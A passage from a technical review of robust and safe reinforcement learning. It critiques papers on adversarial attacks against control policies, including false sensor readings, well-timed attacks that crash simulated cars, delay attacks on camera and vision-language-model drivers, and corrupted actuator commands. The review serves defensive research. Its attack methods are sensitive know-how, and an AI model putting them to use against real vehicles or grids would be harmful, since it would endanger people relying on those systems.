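Liu and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the limit under the maximum-cost attack also meets it under every other attack in the perturbation set. In the table, however, policies trained on the maximum-cost attack exceeded the limit under the maximum-reward attack in five of the six tasks. The theorem requires the worst possible attack, which a critic only approximates. Training on the maximum-reward attack gave lower costs in those five tasks, but three policies still slightly exceeded the limit.

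The attacks in these tests had the same ε as in training, so the results don't show how the policy performs under larger errors. Liu and colleagues also warn that attacking the policy throughout data collection takes a lot of computation and that training may become unstable on complex problems.

### Why smoothness protected reward but not safety

Liu and colleagues also added the smoothness penalty to the same Lagrangian method. The resulting policies kept most of their clean reward, with 534 in Car-Run, 700 in Ant-Run and 436 in Car-Circle. But in Ant-Run the maximum-reward attack still raised the cost to 123, slightly more than for the standard policy. In Car-Circle the maximum-cost attack raised it to 126, compared with 39 for the standard policy. Car-Run was the only task where the penalty helped much, and even there the cost reached 14.

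The smoothing penalty limits how far an attack can move the policy's actions, but it doesn't change the actions the policy takes without an attack. Suppose the speed limit is 10 metres per second, a car has learned to drive at 9.9, and an attack adds 0.4. If smoothing halves the effect, the car drives at 10.1 and still breaks the limit on every step. Adversarial training counts those violations when it updates the policy, so the car learns to drive at 9.5 and stays within the limit under the full attack. The penalty is also the same whether a false reading makes the car speed up or slow down, although only speeding up is dangerous here.

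Using a stronger attacker did not fix the approach. When Liu and colleagues used their own two attacks to find the worst observation for the penalty, the cost in Car-Circle still rose above 90 under the maximum-cost attack. In four of the twelve combinations of task and attack, the policy failed to learn the task. Training on random errors did not help either, as the resulting Car-Run policy had a cost of 184 under attack, the same as with no protection.

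### Errors that build up over time

An attacker may prefer an error that grows from step to step, such as a slow drift in reported position. Xu and colleagues designed *TCRL* for such attacks, which they call temporally coupled. In their model, the error p may change by at most a certain amount at each step, and this allowance grows with the errors already made:

$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert$$

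If α = 0.5 and the first error and the allowance are both 0.01, the error can reach 0.025 on the next step and about 0.05 on the one after.

TCRL does not train an attacker. It calculates bounds on the actions that any false observation within ε could cause, a set written Ω(s), and trains a critic for the cost of always taking the worst of them:

$$\underline{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'\in\Omega(s')} \underline{Q}_c(s',a')\Big]$$

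The cost limit then applies to this worst-case estimate. (The published training loss has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. A minimum would estimate the cost of the mildest attack, so anyone who reproduces the method should check the code.)

Two further constraints require that, over a window of recent steps, successive rewards are not strongly correlated and the spread of rewards does not change abruptly. Xu and colleagues intend these constraints to stop an attacker from predicting the reward.

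They compared TCRL with a standard policy and with Liu and colleagues' training on the maximum-cost attack, using ten random seeds. The entries are average costs.

| Task | Coupled attack: standard | Liu's method | TCRL | Max.-cost attack: standard | Liu's method | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 76.4 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
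| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 282 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL has the lowest cost under the coupled attack in every task, but the advantage is large only for the ball. Under the maximum-cost attack, Liu and colleagues' method is better in all four tasks. Each method does best against the attack it was designed for, so neither result shows general robustness. The headline claim that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190 times comes from a comparison in Car-Run with a policy trained on random noise. In the same task, TCRL's cost is half that of Liu and colleagues' method.

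The coupled attack is also less dangerous than its description suggests. In both car tasks, it harmed the standard policy far less than the maximum-cost attack did. Its objective combines lowering reward with raising cost and gives reward the larger weight, and lowering a car's reward can make it safer by slowing it down. If each error also stays within the usual ball of radius ε, as the paper's main text states, the coupled attacks are a subset of those that Liu and colleagues' theorem covers. The benefit of TCRL would then come from a better estimate of the worst case. However, a formula in the appendix uses the growing allowance as the radius, which would permit larger errors.

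Removing parts of TCRL supports the first explanation. Without the worst-case critic, the cost under the coupled attack rose from 3.8 to 17.5 in Ball-Circle and from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run. Without the reward constraints, the cost fell to zero in both tasks, and the reward fell by 17 per cent. The safety therefore comes mainly from the critic, while the reward constraints increase both reward and cost. TCRL earned a reward of 900 in Car-Run under the coupled attack with almost no violations, while the standard policy earned 882 under the maximum-cost attack with a cost of 282. These results are hard to reconcile in a task that rewards speed and also limits it.

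### Keeping the task learnable

Liu and colleagues widen ε on the same schedule everywhere in the environment. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the right attack strength depends on where the agent is. An agent can recover from very wrong readings on open ground, but the same readings may make it fall off a narrow bridge however well it has trained. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route, but if there isn't, it learns nothing from an attack at full strength.

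Their attacker must therefore leave a share α of the return within reach. For each state and action, let Q_clean be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable under the worst attack. An attack is allowed only if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

With Q_clean = 100, Q_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, the attacker must leave the agent able to earn at least 68 points. Suppose these values are for the route over the bridge, and a detour would earn 90 without an attack and 60 under the worst one. The same formula gives 78 for the detour, so the agent learns to take it if the attacker uses its full allowance. In general, the agent switches to the safer route when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in the clean case. That factor is 1.5 at α = 0.6 and about 0.4 at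 α = 0.3, so a lower α produces a more cautious agent.

The method estimates these best returns because they are not known in advance for a neural policy. A critic learns to predict the return for each attack strength, using a slowly updated copy of the policy. At every step, the attacker tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one that keeps the predicted return above the threshold. It then samples a strength, which exceeds this value only one per cent of the time. An existing gradient-based attack determines the direction of the error.

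Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with three random seeds, starting from a robot that could already run. Robots trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well at that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with randomly chosen strengths gave broader protection. In the main comparison, training against the reward-preserving attacker with α = 0.6 gave better results than either approach at every strength above zero, and it kept more of the return earned when there was no attack. With two other kinds of attack, policies trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength than policies trained with this method.

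This evidence concerns reward on a single robot. For a safety limit, the matching rule would require the attacker to always leave some policy with a cost below d. Schott and colleagues did not test such a rule, and a policy trained with it would not train against attacks that make the limit impossible to meet.

### When no policy can meet the limit

Such attacks can make the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian method grow without bound. If the lowest achievable cost under attack is 7 and the limit is 5, the cost exceeds the limit by at least 2 in every round. With a step size of 0.1, λ then rises by at least 0.2 per round. After a thousand rounds it is at least 200, and the policy has practically no incentive left to do its task.

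Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in power grids in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*. In their three-stage training, a planner sets the cheapest output for each generator, an attacker cuts the output of up to four generators to do the most damage, and a learned policy controls large batteries to bring voltages and power flows back within limits. The worst attacks can make it impossible to meet every limit, and a training procedure that requires a feasible solution then gives the policy nothing to learn from.

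Two measures keep training going. First, the optimisation problems behind the attack and defence stages penalise excess voltage and line load rather than forbidding them, so each problem still has a solution after a severe attack. Second, the multipliers are capped so that the reward does not disappear from the objective. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, it acts like a fixed penalty and has the same weaknesses.

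The third measure is to correct the policy's actions early in training and gradually stop:

$$a = \beta\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{feasible}}$$

Here a_feasible is the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, and β, the weight on the proposed action, rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 steps. It rises because a policy that was always corrected would never learn to respect the limits itself. The method ensures safety only at β = 0, though the paper says it does so throughout training. When the proposed action breaks a limit, any blend with β above 0 is closer to it than the closest permitted action is, so the blend must break a limit too. For example, if the policy proposes 70 megawatts, the limit is 50 and β is 0.25, the battery delivers 55.

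On two standard test grids, the trained policy met every constraint in all 500 test scenarios. Its operating costs differed from those of the reference optimiser by 5.2 per cent on average on the smaller grid and 2.0 per cent on the larger. The policy took 0.21 milliseconds to make a decision, and solving the optimisation problem directly took about 800 times as much computation. If the scenarios were independent, 500 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

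The attacker in this study cuts generation but does not falsify the readings, so the policy always observes the grid's real state. The policy stayed within limits in every test, so each tested attack left at least one safe response. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues show how to keep training stable when some attacks are too strong to counter safely, but they did not test the trained policy on attacks where it had to choose the least harmful way to break a limit.

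## Training driving policies against rare, well-timed attacks

Most of the attackers in the previous section falsified readings at every step, and many aimed only to lower the reward. Neither choice suits driving well, because most moments of a trip are harmless, but a few false readings at a dangerous moment can cause a crash. Researchers have therefore built attackers that choose when to attack or are rewarded only for collisions, and have trained driving policies against them.

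### A few steps decide the crash

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, measured how few false readings a collision takes. In the traffic simulator SUMO, a car has to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and at each step the policy chooses an acceleration between −7.6 and +7.6 metres per second squared. Its reward is

$$r_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t$$

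where v_max is 15 metres per second and c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

A learned attacker decides at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to target. It then searches for a small false observation that makes the policy choose that acceleration. The table gives results for a policy trained with PPO. In the second column, the attacker picks its target accelerations at random.

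| | No attack | Random targets, every step | Learned targets, every step | Learned targets and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked steps per episode | 0 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 2.5 |
| Collision rate | 10% | 46% | 98% | 96% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 13.1 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Driver's total reward | 25.7 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 15.7 |

Across four learning algorithms and two search methods, the well-timed attacker caused collisions in 88 to 98 per cent of episodes by attacking only 2.0 to 3.4 steps on average.

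The reward row is further evidence that lost reward is a poor measure of danger. The random and well-timed attackers lowered the reward by similar amounts, 8.8 and 10.0 points, but the well-timed attacker caused twice as many collisions. Much of the reward lost under the random attacker came from the car slowing down.

An attacker whose reward is the negative of the driver's may prefer stopping the car to crashing it. At 13 metres per second, the driver earns about 0.87 points per step, or 26 over the whole episode. It loses about 14 points if it crashes halfway through (one for the collision and 13 in lost progress), but all 26 if it stands still throughout.

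### From zero-sum to general-sum games

A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a *general-sum* game, the two rewards are independent, so the attacker can try to cause collisions while the driver balances safety against speed.

Early work modelled attacks as zero-sum games. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018) simulated a car that estimates the speed of the car ahead as a weighted average of four sources: a camera, a radar, a roadside sensor and radio messages from the car ahead. The attacker could shift each source by a limited amount, between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and the following car could change the weights. The attacker's payoff was the squared deviation from the ideal gap between the cars, and the following car's was the negative of that.

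When the attacker could falsify only the radio messages, the car learned to rely more on the other sources, and the payoff fell to zero within 100 seconds. When the attacker could falsify all four sources, the gap error reached nearly 10 metres. Reweighting cannot solve that problem, because if every source is at least 0.5 metres per second too high, so is any weighted average of them. The squared payoff is also the same for a gap five metres too wide as for one five metres too short, although only the short gap brings the cars closer to a crash.

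Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that zero-sum training can fail in three ways. Their attacker disturbed the steering and acceleration of a car on an otherwise empty road. Some driving policies became too cautious, and some failed early in training and never recovered. Others adapted to an attacker that always used its full strength, and then performed poorly under different disturbances.

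To fix this, Ma and colleagues gave the attacker a bonus whenever its disturbance stayed below the maximum. Almost any disturbance works against a weak driver, so the attacker earns the bonus by keeping its disturbances small, and uses larger ones only once the driver has improved. The bonus worked best when the driver and attacker each also trained against the average of the other's past behaviour. The driver trained this way never left the road, even when Ma and colleagues trained a new attacker against it. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers did worse on both reward and safety than the driver trained without an adversary.

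*Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) proposed a defence that later papers call DARRL and use as a baseline. It uses an attacker that searches for the false observation most likely to cause a collision, and it trains the driving policy under a constraint enforced by the Lagrangian method. The DARRL results below come from other researchers' comparisons.

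### IGCARL: an attacker that plans ahead

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) object that DARRL's attacker optimises each step separately. A slight change in acceleration may be harmless at first but bring the car into the junction at the wrong moment. Their method, IGCARL, uses SAC to train the attacker to maximise future collisions, so it can set up a crash several steps in advance. The attacker is allowed to attack at every step.

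At each step the attacker picks a target acceleration a_adv from the true observation o. A gradient search with 50 iterations then looks for the error δ that brings the policy's action closest to this target:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \big(a_{\text{adv}} - \pi(o+\delta)\big)^2$$

The search uses the policy's own network, so the attack is white-box. (The published update adds the gradient where it should subtract it, which would move the action away from the target.)

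The driver has the same reward as in *Less is More* and must satisfy two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{i} Q^{\text{adv}}_i(o,a)\big] \le 0.01, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\big] \le 0.01$$

The first constraint limits collision risk. Because the attacker earns 1 for each collision, its critics Q^adv estimate how likely an action is to lead to one. The driver's actions on true observations must have low estimates, so that training on false readings does not teach the driver to misjudge true ones. The second constraint keeps the driver's actions on the true observation o and the false observation o′ close together. If actions run from −1 to 1, it allows them to differ by typically 0.1, or 0.76 metres per second squared. The Lagrangian method enforces both constraints.

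Taking the lower of two critics' estimates is a common precaution against overestimating reward, but it weakens the collision-risk constraint by selecting the more optimistic estimate of danger. Collision rates under attack were also far above one per cent.

Fan and colleagues tested the policies on the same left turn, with 200 episodes per evaluation. Each entry lists the success rate followed by the collision rate, in per cent. TD3 is another general-purpose learning algorithm, and FNI guides the driver with a learned estimate of danger.

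| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 41.3 / 58.7 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1.0 / 99.0 |
| SAC | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.6 | 35.4 / 64.6 | 6.5 / 93.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 57.0 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 45.3 | 5.3 / 76.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 100 / 0 | 98.5 / 1.4 | 16.8 / 83.3 | 4.8 / 92.3 |
| FNI | 100 / 0 | 90.4 / 9.6 | 50.3 / 49.8 | 7.0 / 93.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 / 1.5 | 97.4 / 2.5 | 57.3 / 42.8 | 68.2 / 31.8 |
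| IGCARL | 100 / 0 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 74.5 / 25.5 | 87.2 / 12.8 |

IGCARL does best at the two larger values of ε, but three baselines do slightly better at ε = 0.01. Without an attack, IGCARL drives only 4 per cent slower than PPO. The paper's headline gain of at least 27.9 per cent over the best earlier method is relative, and the difference at ε = 0.05 is 19 percentage points.

IGCARL also succeeds more often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. This should not happen to a fixed policy facing the best possible attack, because every false observation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. Either the stronger attacker had not found its best strategy, or the two columns come from differently trained policies. In either case, 87 per cent may overstate how safe the policy is.

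TD3's results also show the limits of smoothness. Its actions changed less than those of any other baseline when Fan and colleagues introduced small errors in the most sensitive direction, but under the learned attack it almost never completed the turn at ε = 0.03 or 0.05. For each of IGCARL's two constraints, Fan and colleagues give example runs in which the car crashes without the constraint and brakes safely with it. They don't report success rates with either constraint removed, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

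### The criticality-aware method: five attacks in thirty steps

Wei and colleagues argue that constant attacks distort training because the driver hardly ever encounters normal traffic. Their criticality-aware method, CARRL, lets the attacker act on at most five steps of each 30-step episode. The attacker's inputs are the true observation, the action the driver would take on it, and the number of attacks left. It chooses whether to attack and, if so, a target acceleration. It then finds the false observation with the same kind of search as IGCARL. It receives a reward only for collisions.

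A limited budget complicates the attacker's training because the target acceleration has no effect on steps without an attack, and learning from it there would add only noise. Wei and colleagues therefore update the timing decision at every step but the target decision only on attacked steps.

The driver uses SAC and solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t\Big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s_t)\big)\,\big|\,x_t=1\big] \le 0.1$$

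The constraint limits how much the action probabilities may change between the true observation s and the false one s̃. For two normal distributions of equal width, the limit of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations. The average covers only attacked steps (x = 1), because unattacked steps contribute zero and would loosen the limit. If half the steps were unattacked, the attacked steps could average 0.2.

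Attacked steps are also scarce. They make up at most one in six of the steps that SAC stores for training, so a random batch of 64 would average at most about 11. Wei and colleagues keep attacked and unattacked steps in separate stores and draw 32 from each. The attacker and driver take turns training.

They tested the result on the left turn in SUMO against the five-step attacker. The entries are again success and collision rates in per cent.

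| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 17.8 / 82.2 | 12.7 / 87.3 | 10.0 / 90.0 |
| SAC | 89.2 / 10.8 | 43.0 / 56.7 | 12.8 / 87.0 | 9.2 / 90.8 |
| TD3 | 87.3 / 12.7 | 42.3 / 57.7 | 17.5 / 82.5 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 96.3 / 3.7 | 68.0 / 31.8 | 48.2 / 50.5 | 38.7 / 61.3 |
| FNI | 100 / 0 | 43.7 / 56.3 | 23.3 / 76.7 | 12.7 / 87.3 |
| DARRL | 81.7 / 18.3 | 48.2 / 51.8 | 42.2 / 57.8 | 34.8 / 65.2 |
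| CARRL | 100 / 0 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 95.6 / 4.4 | 61.3 / 38.7 |

CARRL did far better than the other methods up to ε = 0.05, but at 0.07 it still crashed in more than a third of episodes. The "at least 22.66%" fewer collisions reported in the abstract is the percentage-point gap between CARRL and SAC-Lagrangian at ε = 0.07. CARRL also outperformed the other methods in traffic lighter and heavier than it had trained in. In heavy traffic, it completed nearly every turn at ε = 0.03 and more than half at 0.07.

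CARRL is safer but drives more slowly, averaging 11.0 metres per second without an attack, against 13.0 for PPO. Over 30 steps, the lower speed reduces reward by about 4 points, while a crash halfway through reduces it by about 14, so slowing down increases average reward if it prevents a crash on more than 28 per cent of trips. This condition is easily met in training, where the attacker can strike in every episode. On roads where attacks are rare, the same reward would favour driving faster. Lower speed does not explain all of CARRL's advantage. At ε = 0.07, SAC-Lagrangian drove at almost the same average speed as CARRL (11.4 against 11.3 metres per second) but crashed much more often.

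The reported results look too precise. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs with 500 test episodes each, so average rates should be multiples of 0.04 percentage points. Figures such as 96.33 and 61.33 per cent do not fit five runs but would fit three. The success rate of 61.33 per cent also has a standard deviation of only 0.29 points, although chance alone should produce one of about 2 points across batches of 500 independent episodes. The runs may have shared test episodes, so the small spread is weak evidence that training is reliable.

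### Comparing the two attackers

The main difference between the two methods is what their attackers may do.

| | IGCARL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked steps out of 30 | Up to 30 | Up to 5 |
| Attacker chooses | Target acceleration | Timing and target acceleration |
| Attacker's information | True observation | True observation, driver's intended action, attacks left |
| Attacker's reward | Collisions | Collisions |
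| Tested ε | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

Both attackers can plan ahead, since both learn to maximise future collisions. At the same ε, IGCARL's attacker could copy any attack by CARRL's, provided it can work out the right moments from the true observation. So CARRL's higher success rate at ε = 0.05 (95.6 per cent, against 87.2 per cent for IGCARL) doesn't show that it is safer, because IGCARL faced a less restricted attacker. The later CARRL paper cites IGCARL but doesn't use it as a baseline, although the two teams overlap.

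Wei and colleagues also removed the budget from their attacker and trained a second driving policy, HFRRL, entirely against this unlimited version. Under unlimited attack, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower than HFRRL's, and its success rate was 6.5 per cent lower. If these are percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons, CARRL had about 33 more episodes in every hundred that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn. Much of its lower collision rate would then come from failing to cross the junction, which is safer than a collision but could still leave the car in the way of traffic.

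CARRL beat HFRRL on both measures, with no attack and under the five-step attack. This comparison is the paper's only ablation, and it doesn't isolate the effect of attack timing. HFRRL's attacker acts at every step, so its driver gets no unattacked experience, whereas CARRL's driver draws half of each batch from such experience. CARRL's advantage could come from well-timed attacks or simply from the ordinary driving in its training data. Training against five randomly timed attacks would help separate the two explanations. Removing the separate stores and the consistency constraint one at a time would also help.

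### Beyond one left turn

Both defences have been shown to work on a single manoeuvre in which the policy controls only acceleration. The policy's input is a short list of numbers rather than raw sensor data, so the attacker changes distances and speeds directly. The size of the error that ε = 0.05 allows depends on how the designers scale those numbers. A distance can be wrong by up to 10 metres if they divide distances by the 200-metre sensing range, but by only 5 centimetres if they leave distances in metres.

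Each driver also faced the kind of attacker it had trained with, while most baselines had never trained against any attacker and DARRL had trained against a different kind. Testing them all against unseen attackers would be fairer. DARRL's success rate varies even without an attack, from 81.7 per cent in the CARRL paper to 98.5 per cent in the IGCARL paper, so part of the measured advantage may depend on how well each team trained its baselines.

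A weak attacker can also make a defence look strong, and attackers are harder to train when they are limited to a few attacks per episode. An untrained attacker then rarely causes a collision, so it has few successes to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, addressed this by first training a model to imitate successful attacks. A new attacker stays close to this model at first and relies on it less as its own results improve. In the hardest setting, this method raised collision rates by more than 10 per cent compared with training from scratch.

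The same paper suggests that a suitable budget depends on the manoeuvre. At ε = 0.05, the imitation model alone caused collisions in 51 per cent of left turns with four attacks and 67 per cent with seven. For merges onto a main road, the figures were 16 and 53 per cent. A driver that withstands five attacks at a junction may therefore need testing with a larger budget elsewhere.

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, extended learned timing to policies that use a camera. In the CARLA simulator, their attacker replaces either the camera image or the speed and route data with a reading from ten steps earlier. Each old reading is genuine, but it no longer matches the other input. The attacker may do this on 30 steps of an episode that lasts at most 50, so these attacks are not rare.

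Well-timed delays raised a PPO policy's collision rate from 6.8 to 35.6 per cent. The rate was 16.8 per cent when a learned attacker altered pixels and 4.0 per cent under random delays. Well-timed delays had an even larger effect on a driving policy built on a vision-language model, raising its collision rate from 2 to 62 per cent, while random delays and altered pixels left it at 2 per cent or below.

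Timing therefore matters for camera-based driving too, but these experiments do not test whether adversarial training helps, because Xiong and Chang trained every driver, including their version of DARRL, on clean observations. They conclude that resistance to altered images does not guarantee resistance to delays. That may well be true, but their version of DARRL did worse under altered pixels, colliding in 32.2 per cent of episodes, than under delays, where it collided in 18.6 per cent.

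## Training for corrupted steering, throttle and brake commands

Most of the driving policies described so far were trained against false sensor readings. An attacker who alters commands leaves the readings alone, so the policy still observes the true state of the road, which makes the theory simpler. The car's braking power is still limited, though, and several of the results below depend on how much of it the car has in reserve.

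### A car with odd steering

Suppose the attacker follows a fixed rule that adds an error η(s) to the command whenever the true state is s. The car then reaches the next state s′ with probability

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = P\big(s' \mid s,\; a + \eta(s)\big)$$

For the policy, this is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the car handles oddly, perhaps pulling to the left whenever another vehicle is alongside. Standard results therefore guarantee, as they do not under false observations, that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best in every state. Ordinary training can search for that policy.

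Even the best policy may perform badly under attack. If the attacker has full control of the only brake, P′ does not depend on the brake command, so every policy brakes equally badly and no training helps once the attack is under way. Beforehand, a policy could at most learn to drive slowly enough, or far enough behind other vehicles, that it rarely needs to brake. A second brake that the attacker can't reach would help more.

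### Replacing a command or mixing it

An attacker may also adapt to the policy, which turns the problem into a game. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions of it. In the replacement model, the attacker's action ā takes the place of the policy's action a with probability α. In the mixing model, the actuators always receive a blend of the two:

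$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

They compare replacement to a sudden push on a robot, and mixing to a steady force, such as the extra weight when the robot is heavier than expected.

If α = 0.1, the car's command is −4 m/s² and the attacker's is +2.5 m/s², the blended command is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 2.5 = −3.35 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 15²/(2 × 3.35) = 33.6 metres, instead of 28.1 metres without the attack.

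Replacement gives the same average acceleration, but the stopping distance varies from one stop to the next. At ten commands a second, the car sends about 45 commands during the stop, of which four or five are replaced on average. A replacement adds more distance the earlier it comes, about 2.5 metres at 15 m/s and about 0.3 metres at 2 m/s.

A trained policy can compensate for mixing by commanding a stronger action than it needs. For example, a command of −4.72 m/s² produces the intended −4 m/s². This doesn't work in an emergency that requires full braking. If the brakes can deliver at most −8 m/s², commanding that maximum produces only −6.95 m/s², and the policy can compensate only by braking earlier or keeping a longer gap. With these limits, the car can slow down only if α, the attacker's share of the mix, is below about 0.76.

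The two models also differ in what the best policy looks like. Under replacement, the expected value of a step is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,Q(s,\bar a)$$

The policy's action appears only in the first term and the attacker's only in the second, so the policy's best action does not depend on what the attacker does in that step. Tessler and colleagues proved that the replacement model always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, and that the model is a special case of a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary chooses the dynamics from a set.

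When the attacker's command is mixed with the policy's, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a car must swerve around an obstacle straight ahead, steering can range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the size of the swerve in either direction. If the car always steers to 1, an attacker whose command has weight α = 0.1 can steer to −1 and reduce the swerve to 0.8. If the car picks a side by coin toss, the attacker steers against it only half the time, and the average swerve is 0.9. This works only if the attacker can't read the command before altering it. An attacker with access to the link between the policy and the actuators may well be able to read it, and would then limit the swerve to 0.8 on either side.

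Tessler and colleagues tested both models on simulated robots using DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, with α set to 0.1 after tuning on one robot. In most environments, policies trained with either model beat standard DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some commands, and they also did better without any disturbance. The tests did not include an attacker trained against the finished policy, so they are better evidence of robustness to faults than to attacks.

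On a pole-balancing task, training with the replacement model did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an attacker that is too strong keeps the agent from learning to balance. The mixing model was very sensitive to training settings. In theory, it should not matter under replacement which player gets more updates, but performance fell when the attacker got more.

### A critic in place of the attacker

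Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training an attacker. They let the attacker add any error δ of size up to ε to each command, and train a critic that assumes the worst such error at every future step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big]$$

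TCRL's critic applies the same idea to cost and false observations. The policy maximises a weighted sum of this critic and an ordinary one, with weights near one half. The two critics' updates to the policy sometimes conflict. When they do, the TD3 version removes from each update the part that opposes the other.

The table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest of four attacks. The third column of results is for the higher-scoring of Tessler and colleagues' two models.

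| Robot | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | Replacement or mixing | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 5,330 → 2,130 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,887 → 778 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 11,167 → 2,902 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

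The new method scores highest in every test, but under the strongest attack its lead over the next best method is within the reported errors on every robot except perhaps Ant. Its return under that attack is also 54 to 75 per cent lower than its return without an attack. A version built on PPO shows a clearer gain on Hopper, where the return under attack rises from 1,473 to 2,575.

The 2019 models perform badly here even without an attack, which seems to conflict with Tessler and colleagues' finding that they improve clean performance. Both results could be true, because that finding was relative to DDPG, a weaker baseline than TD3. Designers should therefore measure the clean performance of an action-robust policy rather than assume that training for robustness preserves it.

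These results are limited evidence of safety for two reasons. The strongest test attack uses the same kind of critic that the method trains with, so a different attacker might do more damage. The results also include only returns, with no counts of falls or collisions.

### When the attacker has two ways to hurt

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, do include a safety limit. In their model, the policy π and the attacker π̄ jointly determine the next state, which covers altered commands as well as pushes from outside. Safety is a score that must stay above b, the mirror image of a cost that must stay below d:

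$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J_r(\pi,\bar\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\bar\pi} J_u(\pi,\bar\pi) \ge b$$

The formula has two minimisations, and the attacker that does most damage to the reward need not be the one that does most damage to safety. This breaks the usual Lagrangian method, which trains against a single attacker. Suppose a driving policy could face either of these attackers and needs a safety score of 8:

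| Attacker | Reward | Safety score | Reward + λ(safety − 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds braking | 4 | 10 | 4 + 2λ |
| Adds throttle | 12 | 5 | 12 − 3λ |

A single attacker that minimises the last column will add braking as long as λ is below 1.6. The safety score is then 10, well above the limit, so the Lagrangian update lowers λ further. The policy passes every check in training but fails when an attacker adds throttle instead.

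Ganguly and colleagues replace the Lagrangian term with a large fixed penalty that applies only when safety falls short, λ·max(0, b − J_u). With λ = 30, attacking the throttle lowers the total to 12 − 90 = −78, so the attacker now chooses throttle and the policy learns from the violation. A policy that is safe under every attacker incurs no penalty. However, the penalty weight must again be chosen by hand, and the experiments used 30 for one task and 50 for the other.

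The RHC-UCRL algorithm is not given the dynamics in advance. It keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, chooses the policy using the most favourable model in the set, and chooses the attacker using the least favourable. The set shrinks as data accumulates.

The guarantee is that two running totals grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode tend to zero. The first, *regret*, adds up the gap in worst-case performance between each episode's policy and the best policy. The second, the violation total, adds up the safety shortfalls, and a very safe episode can't offset an unsafe one. If the violation total grew with the square root of the number of episodes, the average shortfall after 10,000 episodes would be a tenth of the average after 100.

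The list of assumptions is long:

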